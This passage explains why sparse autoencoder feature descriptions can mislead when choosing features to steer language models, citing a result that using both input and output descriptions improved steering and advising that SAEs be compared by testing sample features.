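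The descriptions may also explain part of the gap, because they came from texts that activate the features, while the steering score measures whether the output expresses the described concept. A feature that responds to currency but promotes the names of countries could steer reliably and still score badly. *From Input to Output* reports that, in a separate test on 500 pairs of features and concepts, selecting features using both input and output descriptions improved steering by 23% over using all the features.

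Wang and colleagues warn that ranking SAEs by interpretability alone can put them in the wrong order for steering. The interpretability score is still useful for searching or reading a dictionary, since it measures how well the descriptions predict activations. For steering, it is safer to try a sample of features from each candidate SAE and compare the outputs.
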